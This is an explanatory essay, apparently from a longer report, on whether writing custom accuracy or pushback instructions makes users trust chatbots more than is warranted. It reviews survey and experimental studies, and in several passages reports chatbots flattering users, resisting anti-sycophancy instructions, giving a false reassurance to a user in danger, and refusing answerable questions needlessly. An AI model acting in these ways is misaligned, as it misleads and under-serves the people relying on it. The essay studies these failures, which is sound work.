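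Average trust rose from 3.57 before the conversations to 3.85 afterwards, an increase of 0.28 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40) that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the questionnaire at the start measured trust in automated agents in general, while the one at the end measured trust in this particular chatbot.

Participants, nearly all of whom had used chatbots before, may have trusted a polite chatbot running on GPT-4.1 more than automated systems in general even before they touched a slider. A higher rating for the chatbot afterwards does not necessarily mean that their trust in it rose. Park and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem, because its first rating concerned language models in general and the later ones concerned the model on the screen.

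Even if trust in the chatbot rose, the sliders may not have been the cause. Each participant exchanged six turns with it in each of three conversations, and the essay writers' trust rose over fewer turns without any sliders. To measure the sliders' effect, Jayasiriwardene and colleagues would need a group who talked to a chatbot with a fixed personality, and both groups would have to rate that same chatbot before and after.

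This kind of trust also probably does not concern accuracy. Participants compared the chatbot to a close friend or a therapist, and seven described it as something they could count on. None of the three conversations involved questions with right or wrong answers. Two participants thought that a "more rough and honest" style was closer to how a friend talks. A user who instructs a chatbot to push back may make the same association, and a rough manner would then seem honest to her whether or not the criticism was correct.

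The sliders also gave people less control than they may have felt they had. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise social chatbots, calls it "pseudo-autonomy" when users feel that they shape the AI but its provider still decides much of what it does.

### One's own settings and someone else's

To test whether authorship matters, researchers have to give some people a chatbot that others have shaped. Chen did this with companion chatbots in *Tailoring Your AI Friend*. One group of 85 people chose their chatbot's name, gender and personality. Another 82 people each received a randomly assigned chatbot that matched the choices of someone in the first group. As with Langer's football cards, this matching means that a difference between the groups can't come from one group having better chatbots.

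Chen reports that customisation had positive indirect effects on people's opinion of the chatbot, their enjoyment and their intention to use it again, through their sense of control and several other feelings. These indirect effects don't show whether people who chose their chatbot liked it more overall than people who were given one.

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, randomly assigned 162 people to a companion chatbot with no picture, a picture chosen from a gallery, or a picture generated from the user's own text prompt. Everyone then chatted for ten minutes. Generating a picture improved rapport, and the type of picture accounted for about 4% of the variation in rapport ratings. But users who generated a picture probably also liked it better than anything in the gallery. The experiment had no group that received other people's generated pictures, so it can't separate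 the benefit of writing the prompt from the benefit of a more appealing picture. Rapport is also a poor substitute for believed accuracy, since people can enjoy a friend's company without relying on the friend's facts.

In the same experiment, the chatbot adjusted its style to the user's at every turn for half of the participants and kept a fixed style for the other half. An analysis of the conversations showed that the adjusting chatbot followed users' style better over time, but participants judged it to be less adaptive than the fixed one (*d* = 0.48). Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes made the chatbot seem incoherent. People can therefore be wrong about whether a chatbot is adapting to them, even when the evidence is in the text they are reading. These users had not asked the chatbot to adapt, and a user who had asked might look for signs of it and find them, as the people with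 the imaginary word-puzzle AI did.

Differences between prompts create a further difficulty. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people rated posts that language models had altered using prompts supplied by the researchers. Prompts to fit the post to LinkedIn or to add an idea produced posts rated about 0.2 points more trustworthy than those produced by the prompt "Refine this post." That gap was as large as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model. Telling the model not to sound like AI made no clear difference.

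The raters had not written any of these prompts, so authorship can't explain the differences. A researcher who compared users' detailed instructions with her own one-line instruction could find the same gap and mistake it for an effect of authorship. Matching the instructions, as Chen matched the chatbots, would remove most of this difference but not all, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a stricter experiment, one participant would write an accuracy instruction and ask questions, and a partner would see the same instruction, questions and replies. Both would then estimate how many replies were correct.

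## People who write standing instructions

None of these experiments involved people who had chosen to save an instruction. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Marita Skjuve and colleagues surveyed 169 people who had customised a chatbot. Several participants felt more confident in the chatbot's answers because they had set its rules. This comes close to supporting the claim, but a survey can't show whether the answers had also improved.

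### The survey and its questions

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Skjuve and colleagues recruited people in the US and the UK through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. All of them reported experience with "social AI", which here includes ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots. The researchers asked 1,071 people whether they had personalised an AI "in a more permanent way" than through one-off prompts, for example with custom instructions or by creating a character. They kept the 213 who said yes, then dropped 16 who seemed to have misunderstood what customisation meant and 28 who appeared to have used AI to write their answers.

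Of the remaining 169 participants, 63% had customised ChatGPT or another OpenAI service, and 89% used their AI for practical help such as writing, coding or analysis. Participants wrote an average of 207 words each in answer to open questions about why they had customised the AI, which traits they had emphasised and how it differed from one they had not customised. The researchers labelled each answer by its meaning, grouped the labels into themes and agreed on the themes through discussion. They did not calculate how often different readers agreed on a label, and they warn that their percentages are only a rough guide.

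None of the 11 published questions mentions trust or accuracy. Participants who wrote about trust raised it themselves, so others may have felt the same without saying so. One question was about the best part of customising an AI and none was about the worst, which probably made the answers more favourable.

### What people asked for

About 41 participants (24%) had customised their AI to make it more trustworthy and reliable, and about 32 (19%) wanted more pushback. Participants could have several motives, and the most common (83%) was to get more useful help with less effort.

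One participant wanted the AI to say when it did not know an answer, and added "(no hallucination)". Another told it to "double check and triple check its answers with credible sources". Some hoped that customising the AI would reduce the need for constant checking. Unlike the visa user, who stopped checking after her instruction seemed to work, these people wanted to check less from the start.

A user who asks for sources can check them, but she may trust the answer without opening them. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised trust even when they were random. A request to triple-check is harder to verify, because a chatbot can say it checked an answer three times even if it didn't.

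For some participants, reliability meant consistency. One complained that an AI without customisation needed prompting every time and sometimes understood the same person differently. Users can observe consistency for themselves, but a consistent chatbot can still be wrong, for example by giving the same incorrect visa deadline every week. The 24% therefore includes people whose trust may have depended little on accuracy.

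People who wanted pushback asked for bluntness, honesty and a willingness to disagree. One wanted the AI to be harsh when they had not finished their tasks. This person could easily tell whether the criticism was deserved, because they knew which tasks were unfinished. Others wanted help finding weak arguments or poor decisions, and users have less to check that kind of criticism against.

Clark and colleagues collected 128 custom instructions shared on Reddit. Many concerned uncertainty, sources or disagreement, and some relied on doubtful theories of how a model works. For example, some users told the model to act as the most qualified expert on a subject. Another wrote "temperature: 0.2", but temperature, which controls randomness, is set outside the conversation, so an instruction does not change it.

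Clark and colleagues describe such prompts as folklore that people copy because they trust whoever shared them, without any test of whether the prompts work. If people trust outputs more after copying an instruction, authorship can't be the reason. The extra trust may come from the recommendation, much as participants in the sham-AI experiments expected more from a system after researchers had described it favourably.

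### Why some people felt more confident

According to Skjuve and colleagues, several participants had more confidence in the AI's answers because they had decided how it should sound, what it should value, which sources it should use or what limits it should keep to. The researchers give no quotation or count for this. Limiting a chatbot to official sources or telling it which questions not to answer could prevent errors, but choosing its tone gives the user no reason to expect fewer factual mistakes.

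One participant said that their customised system had reached "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". The survey does not report how the participant knew this or how accurate the system had been before. The remark gives only one of the four numbers needed to calculate trust inflation, the user's belief after customising. Even if the participant had checked 50 answers and found 46 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%.

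The clearest individual account comes from *Generative Confidants*, a study by Volpato and colleagues of 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary for two weeks, could share their chats, and then gave an interview. One participant, called Miran in the study, reported trusting the AI slightly more after giving it specific instructions on how to respond, and named those instructions as the reason. Seventeen of the 24 described learning to shape the AI's responses as part of how their trust developed.

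Some effects of these people's instructions were easy to see. One person asked a chatbot to write less and received a reply of a few words. Another, Xiam, felt disconnected from an AI's replies, changed the prompt, and wrote in the next diary entry about feeling "more seen". People who want emotional support are the best judges of whether they feel understood, so Xiam had good evidence that the new prompt worked, while the visa user has no comparable evidence about dates.

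Volpato and colleagues suggest that customising an AI may make it familiar, and that familiarity can feel like trust even to someone who has never considered whether the AI is reliable. Attachment might also make people more tolerant of mistakes. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, cited by Skjuve and colleagues, people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. A user who forgives a wrong date may continue to trust the AI as much as before.

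Confidence could also lead people to supervise an AI less. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), which examines AI assistance for people conducting interviews, one participant said they would "loosen the level of control" over a model they had trained, because they would already have decided to trust it. The case was hypothetical, and training a model involves more than writing an instruction, but the participant, like the visa user, treated preparation as a substitute for supervision.

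Skjuve and colleagues warn that "a better-behaved system is not necessarily a more accurate one". They speculate that people may take customisation as a sign that an AI is more truthful, and so trust it too much. They did not test any of the participants' chatbots. They cite the survey of the German university's chatbot in support, but the university, not the users, had customised that chatbot, so the survey is little evidence of how writing one's own instructions affects trust.

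### Instructions that people thought had failed

Other participants in the survey had less faith in customisation. One found recent models "awfully sycophantic", or too quick to flatter and agree, and "quite resistant to my instructions" to stop. They also could not stop the AI from ending its paragraphs with offers of further help. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, changed ChatGPT's custom instructions to put honesty before validation and concluded that "it doesn't work".

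Another survey participant thought customisation made no difference to their relationship with the AI, because "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an OpenAI announcement of the GPT-5.1 models, Simo similarly writes that style presets such as "friendly" or "cynical" change the style of the responses but not the model's capabilities. An accuracy instruction may do more than a preset, but only testing the answers can show whether it does.

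A single user's reports can also conflict. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and reported that it now pushed back. The same user also reported testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, all of which it supported, and switching to Grok, a rival chatbot. The paper does not give the order of these events, so the instruction may have worked permanently or only for a while.

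The user's test was sensible because someone who plants a flaw in a plan knows what the chatbot should find, and can run the test with and without the instruction. But a chatbot that finds the planted flaw may still miss subtler ones that the user doesn't know about.

About 70% of participants in the survey by Skjuve and colleagues later changed their first version because they were unhappy with the result, so they evidently did not treat an instruction as a guarantee. But users notice an irritating tone more easily than a false date, and the survey doesn't report which problems led to the changes. People who blame their own wording for errors, as some users of the experimental news feed did, could also regain trust with each new version.

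Many participants (41%) involved the AI in customising itself. One asked it to improve a prompt because it "know[s] more about itself than I do". Wang, Beeghly and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *Personalization in Practice*. In spring 2025, they had people put standard questions to their own chatbots. ChatGPT told 39% of the users who had entered their name in its customisation settings that it did not know their name. If a chatbot can be wrong about whether it has a user's name, its claim to be following an accuracy instruction is also weak evidence that it is doing so.

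### Feeling in control without full trust

For most participants in *Generative Confidants*, feeling in control of a conversation did not mean fully trusting the AI. Eleven of the 24 had come to trust it more after confirming that its information was credible. One compared an answer with a doctor's advice, and another liked being able to ask for references. Their trust came partly from checking, so they differ from the people the claim describes, who trust the AI instead of checking it.

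Their readiness to hold users responsible for bad outcomes may be weaker than it looks. Volpato and colleagues note that most took the question to be about people in general, and might answer differently about harm to themselves. The chats also contained assurances that would be hard to judge. One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The AI replied that it had seen many people in the same situation and that none of their abusers had found them. A chatbot has no such experience, and the study does not report whether the participant believed the claim.

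Feeling in control is poor evidence of how much an AI influences you. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI that suggested opinionated text. They felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, yet several acknowledged that accepting suggestions could shift the content in directions they had not intended.

People who ask for pushback seem to trust a chatbot more when it disagrees with them, but people who receive disagreement without asking may trust it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed opinions with one of several versions of an AI, whose instructions they had not written. Trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 among those who used a version designed to be objective and 4.26 among those who used the ordinary version, which was already fairly sycophantic. People who request pushback may already like it, or making the request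 may make criticism more welcome. Researchers could find out by randomly choosing who writes a pushback instruction and then giving everyone the same critical replies.

### What self-reports can establish

Miran's clear account is enough on its own to show that at least some people trust an AI more because they have told it how to respond. The accounts can't show how common this reasoning is, or whether writing the instruction caused the trust. People who already trust AI may be more willing to spend time customising it.

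Surveys of this kind may also miss people who tried an instruction and dropped it. Suppose 1,000 people write an accuracy instruction that has no effect. By chance, 300 of them see fewer errors afterwards, and 80% of these keep the instruction, while only 20% of the other 700 do. A survey of the 380 people who kept it would find that 63% saw fewer errors, compared with 30% of everyone who tried it.

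Changes to the models are a further problem, because people compare their customised AI with one they remember. Of the participants Skjuve and colleagues surveyed, 78% had used their AI for at least six months, during which providers released new models. Simo writes that GPT-5.1 is more factual than GPT-5 and follows custom instructions more reliably. A user who had instructed her AI to be accurate could have noticed both improvements at once and credited her instruction for the drop in errors.

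Researchers could reduce these problems by recruiting people who already have a standing instruction and switching it off on randomly chosen days, without telling them which. Each evening, participants would estimate how many of the day's answers were correct, and the researchers would check a sample. If people give the same estimates on both kinds of day, they can't tell when their instruction is working. Comparing the estimates with the checked answers would show whether they trust the chatbot too much.

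### How many people write instructions

No published figure appears to exist for the share of chatbot users who write custom instructions. *Offscript* (2025), which presents a tool for testing whether models follow these instructions, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how people use the feature. In a study by Skjuve and colleagues, 213 people passed the screening question, 20% of those who answered it. This percentage can't be generalized to the population because everyone who answered already had experience with social AI, and the question also covered custom characters and purpose-built chatbots. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

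Figures for related features are hard to interpret. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 60% of 400 ChatGPT users had facts about them saved in its memory, but more than half of these people did not know that the memory existed. Far fewer may have saved an instruction, because that takes a deliberate act. Noshin and colleagues estimate from keywords that 8% of the Reddit discussions they collected concerned prompts or instructions against sycophancy, but this does not show what share of users write them.

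OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* presents custom instructions and memory as ways to make the chatbot behave "more like a reliable teammate". Simo writes that many people prefer simple, guided choices and that "power users" want finer control, which suggests that people who write their own instructions are a minority. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT when GPT-5.1 came out, so even 1% of them would be over 8 million people.

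## Whether accuracy and pushback instructions work

Whether an instruction causes trust inflation depends partly on how much it improves the answers. Researchers measure the improvement by giving a model the same questions with and without the instruction. In recent tests, some instructions made the answers users received much more reliable, some had no clear effect, and a few did harm.

An instruction can lead a model to decline to answer, search the web if it has a search tool, name its sources, or redo a calculation before giving the result. But no instruction can supply a fact that the model didn't learn in training and can't look up. If a country changed its visa deadline last week and a chatbot can't search the web, telling it to be accurate can at best get it to admit that it doesn't know.

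### Why models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why such admissions are rare. A model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Larger models stop making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has hardly seen a particular birthday can only guess it. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers mostly compare models by the share of questions they get right. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point and "I don't know" has none, so this scoring favours models that guess.

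OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By the usual score, the share of all questions answered correctly, o4-mini is slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time.

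Training made that difference, and it is less obvious that a sentence from a user could do the same. Willison (2024), in *6th August 2024*, reproduces a prompt for drafting email replies in which Apple told its model "Do not hallucinate". Yoav Goldberg (2024), in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, found the idea silly at first, but argues that it can work only if recalling a fact and improvising one involve different processes inside the model, and the model connects the words "don't hallucinate" with that difference.

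Goldberg thinks the first condition holds, because researchers have been able to tell from a model's inner layers whether it is producing a falsehood or facing an unanswerable question. Developers can meet the second by training the model on contrasting examples, and Goldberg guesses they have done this for recent commercial models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this. In its experiments, rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This suggests that a model can learn when to decline, but not whether it will do so when a user asks it to.

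### What declining does to accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it is told to say when it doesn't know, it declines 15 questions, gets 77 right and gets 8 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 91% (77 of 85), but the user receives three fewer correct answers.

The gain comes entirely from which questions the model declined, since the instruction gave it no new knowledge. Of the 15 answers it withheld, 12 would have been wrong and 3 right. If it had declined 15 questions at random, it would have withheld about 3 wrong answers and 12 right ones, and accuracy among the rest would still be 80%.

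A user whose trust in the answers she receives rises by 11 percentage points is not overestimating this instruction's effect. She loses 3 correct answers and avoids 12 wrong ones, so she is better off if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong visa deadline probably does much more harm than that.

A user can also see some of her instruction's effect. If the model declines 15% of questions, the chance that it declines none of the next 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. If she has asked 20 questions of the usual difficulty and never received an "I don't know", she should suspect that the model declines less than 15% of the time under her instruction.

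### Permission to say "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *I-CALM*, using PopQA, a set of factual questions that emphasizes obscure facts. They asked three models the questions, first without special instructions and then with a request to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. After each refusal, they made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table shows their results per 100 questions, rounded.

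| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 45 | 52 | 3 | 47% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 48 | 23 | 30 | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 31 | 66 | 4 | 32% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 88% |

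The answers GPT-5 mini still gave were far more reliable, but it withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. Gemini withheld only 16% of its right answers but still gave about half of its wrong ones. Llama, a small model from 2024, answered only 1 question in 500, so its 88% figure has no practical use. The instruction's effect on one of these models is a very poor guide to its effect on the others.

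Zong and colleagues also wrote a longer prompt that caused fewer needless refusals. It asks the model to state its confidence and announces a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering beats declining when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4

that is, when p is above 70%. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of its right answers. However, only about 65% of the answers it gave were right. A model that judged its own chances correctly and followed the rule would have scored above 70%.

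The prompt also lists five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence", which resemble the general accuracy instructions users write. When Zong and colleagues added the principles to the rest of the prompt, GPT-5 mini gave about 3 fewer right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is an improvement, but the prompt already included the scores and the confidence rating, so the principles might do less alone. When the researchers also counted the best guesses, the overall error rate changed only modestly, so the prompt mostly changed which answers users saw. No published study appears to have tested the words "be accurate" by themselves on a current model.

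A model that declines to answer may still have been able to. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems whose answers were either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for about a third of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Adding the random word "Cerulean" as an option had almost the same effect.

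Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the problems that the models had declined. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so they may have solved only a third and guessed the rest, but that would still mean many needless refusals. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions changed little, so the problem may be limited to certain kinds of task.

Getting a model to abstain when told to is easier than getting it to abstain only when it should. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test that gave models 100 questions and none of the evidence needed to answer them. When told to abstain in such cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. A model that refused everything would also have scored 100. In a separate test that included answerable questions, the two GPT-4o models needlessly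 declined 10% of those.

### Sources and second checks

Unlike an instruction to be accurate, an instruction to use sources can give a model facts it lacks, because a search may turn them up. Few controlled tests have examined users' requests for sources, but researchers have tested what happens when a model receives a source. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 false statements, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. They then repeated each question with the best-matching passage from a collection of web pages.

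With the passage, the share of myths that Llama 4 accepted fell from 8% to 0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 8% to 10%. There were 50 statements, so Llama 4 accepted four fewer myths and Gemini accepted one more. When Koopman and Zuccon instead supplied one-sided passages, which a model had written to support the myths, Gemini accepted 51% of the myths and Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar weakness in newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Among the sources they tested, false answers influenced the models particularly strongly when they appeared to come from a lookup tool. An instruction to search may therefore make answers only as reliable as the pages the search finds. "Use only official sources" is a better instruction than "use sources" if the model follows it and the official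 page is up to date.

Asking a model to check its work can also help. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models try to prove false mathematical statements. The small model Qwen3-4B did so in 55.5% of cases. A prompt against this reduced the rate to 43.7%, and using one step to write the proof and another to verify it reduced the rate to 43.1%. Adding a warning to both steps that the model might be too agreeable lowered it to 32.1%. A single line in a settings page is unlikely to set up a separate verification step, so users will probably see an improvement closer to that from the prompt alone.

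### Asking for short answers

Some instructions reduce accuracy even though they only concern style. The best-known example is *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a study by Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems. Giskard gave 17 models either neutral instructions or requests for brevity, such as "Answer this question in a few words". Many of the questions contained a false premise that a good answer would reject. One asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Three models judged the answers by majority vote, and two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

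Instructions to be brief significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own announcement (Dora, 2025), puts the largest drop at 20%. Resistance fell from 84% to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 74% to 63% for GPT-4o. Dora suggests that a model needs more words to correct a false premise than to go along with it. If so, brevity should reduce accuracy less on plain questions, such as one about a date, but the test did not measure these separately.

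Newer models have since replaced these. Giskard's follow-up, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted hallucination little or no better than models from 18 months earlier, but it reports no new comparison of short and ordinary answers. More recent evidence suggests that length still matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how much a model is allowed to write before answering determines whether it gives in or corrects itself when a user challenges it.

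Asking for brevity may therefore be a clearer source of trust inflation than any accuracy instruction. The user can see that the model kept its reply short, which may raise her trust, but she can't see any loss of accuracy. Users may also ask for both brevity and accuracy, and lose through the first request what they gain through the second. Apple's email prompt combined an accuracy instruction with a 50-word limit on replies.

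### Asking for less flattery

Pushback instructions have strong effects on some current models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a language model play users who spend five messages pressing for the answer they want. Another model then judged whether the chatbot had given in or flattered the user. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the chatbot to put accuracy first, using 390 such conversations for nearly every chatbot.

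Sycophancy fell in all eight models. The share of conversations with a failure dropped from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra. The smallest improvement was 24 percentage points. The surveyed user who could not stop a chatbot's flattery may have had an older model or a weaker instruction. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* contained rules about holding a position under pressure and keeping conclusions in proportion, and few users write instructions that thorough.

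The same prompt made the chatbots colder. In 110 further conversations, the judge looked for replies that ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. The rate of these failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth avoided this problem, but with it Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9% instead of 7.4%. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

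Shorter instructions have given less consistent results. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested "Do not be sycophantic" together with a request to ignore the user's premise. The combination partly helped Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but left sycophancy largely unchanged in some other models and increased it in others. The models had to answer with a single "yes" or "no", which may have made the instruction harder to apply if they need a longer response to reconsider.

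Resisting the user is also only useful when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions and added a claim about the answer, either from the user or from a reliable source such as a textbook. Half the claims were correct and contradicted the model's earlier wrong answer. Prompts against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept claims from the reliable source. The two effects were strongly correlated (0.87) among four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A user who writes "don't just agree with me" may therefore find the chatbot less likely to accept a correction copied from the embassy's website.

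*FIGS* reports a more favourable result. Some users in its conversations gave good evidence, and the judge never found a chatbot refusing to accept it, with either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. The results may differ because the users in *FIGS* explained their case over several messages, while those in the other experiment stated an answer in one line.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how two pushback prompts, which they call reflective and assertive, affected ordinary accuracy in two small open models.

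| | No special prompt | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| Gave in to the user | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Academic questions right (MMLU) | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Trivia questions right (TriviaQA) | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | |
| Gave in to the user | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Academic questions right (MMLU) | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| Trivia questions right (TriviaQA) | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% |

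Either prompt made Qwen slightly less deferential but cut its correct answers to trivia questions by almost half. A user who noticed only the extra disagreement would have trusted the model more after it had become worse. Scores on a harder set of academic questions hardly changed. Both models date from 2024 and are much smaller than those behind popular chatbots, which may not be affected in the same way.

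### Invented faults

In the same experiments, small models reviewed mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The reflective prompt reduced Llama's average rate of positive feedback from 49% to 25%, and the assertive prompt reduced Qwen's from 42% to 21%. These figures measure the tone of the reviews, so they do not show whether the criticism became more accurate.

Some models overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge disputes in which one party was the user. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by default, but favoured the other party when told not to be sycophantic. Someone who asked it for an honest view of a quarrel could have mistaken this new bias for honesty.

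Simply asking a model to reconsider can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 4 of its 20 correct answers (20%) on causal reasoning problems. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Several other models abandoned none. Telling a model that it had made an error caused such reversals, but criticizing its reasoning without claiming an error did not. "Check each step" may therefore be safer than "find the mistake", which implies that there is one.

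None of these experiments counted how many faults a model invents in sound work when a user asks for harsh criticism. Measuring this would require documents with a known flaw and documents without one. Suppose a model reviews 20 business plans of each kind. Without an instruction, it finds the flaw in 8 of the flawed plans and raises a serious but false objection to 2 of the sound ones. When told to "be harsh", it finds 16 flaws and raises 10 false objections. The instruction doubles the number of flaws found but lowers the share of justified objections from 80% (8 of 10) to 62% (16 of 26). The user would miss fewer problems but have less reason to trust each criticism.

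### Why experience seldom reveals the effect

Even a user who knows every right answer can easily miss a small change in the number of errors. For example, an AI might answer 78 of 100 questions correctly without an accuracy instruction and 81 of the same 100 with it.

| | Right with the instruction | Wrong with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 72 | 6 |
| **Wrong without it** | 9 | 13 |

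The instruction seems to have fixed 9 answers and spoiled 6. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, ignores the 85 questions on which nothing changed. If the instruction makes no difference, each of the other 15 is as likely to change for the better as for the worse, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 is

p = 2 × [C(15, 9) + C(15, 10) + … + C(15, 15)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 9,949 / 32,768 ≈ 0.61

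where C(15, k) is the number of ways in which k of the 15 tosses can come up heads. A useless instruction would therefore produce a split this uneven about 61% of the time. With 15 changed answers, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 to pass the usual 5% threshold, which would mean a rise from 78 to 87.

The 3-point gain could still be real. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, she would need about 1,300 questions, each asked with and without the instruction. If she used different questions for the two conditions, as people do in everyday use, she would need about 2,800 for each.

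### How to test an instruction

A user can still run a smaller test of whether an instruction helps, but she can expect it to reveal only large effects. She should collect questions like the ones she normally asks and write down the correct answers from a reliable source before she sees the chatbot's. The visa user could start with the deadlines she looked up on the embassy's website.

Each question needs two new conversations, one with the instruction and one without, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Saved memories should be off, and the model and its access to web search should be the same both times. Asking everything within a day or two reduces the risk that the provider updates the model partway through. Someone else should shuffle the answers and remove any sign of whether the instruction was used, because a user who hopes for an improvement may mark a vague answer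 more generously.

She should count right, wrong and declined answers separately. Otherwise, a model that declines everything would seem to have solved the problem of errors, and one that declines sensibly would seem to have become less accurate. For each declined question, she can ask for a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did, to see how many right answers she loses by using the instruction.

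Some answers will change between runs even if the instruction has no effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their sycophancy tests with the same prompts, the failure rates moved by 3 to 5 percentage points. The user therefore needs a second run without the instruction to see how many answers change by chance. If 14 answers change between the two runs without the instruction, 15 changes with it are not evidence that it had an effect.

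Testing a pushback instruction requires different material. She can take ten pieces of her own work that an expert has approved, plant one serious error in a copy of each, and ask the model to review all twenty with and without the instruction. She can then count how many planted errors the model misses and how many errors it invents in the originals.

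## Whether users check answers or act on wrong ones

Few people will test an instruction this carefully. If it leaves them too trusting, the harm depends on whether they still check the answers.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias produces commission errors, in which people act on a system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. People with the computer missed events it hadn't pointed out and followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments in front of them showed something else. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

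The visa user could make both errors. If she books a flight around a wrong deadline, she makes a commission error. She also told the chatbot to "say if you are unsure", which makes it a monitor of its own answers. If she assumes an answer is safe because it has no warning, and misses a mistake in it, she makes an omission error.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured commission errors with a chatbot. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their participants solved seven reworded problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known original problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

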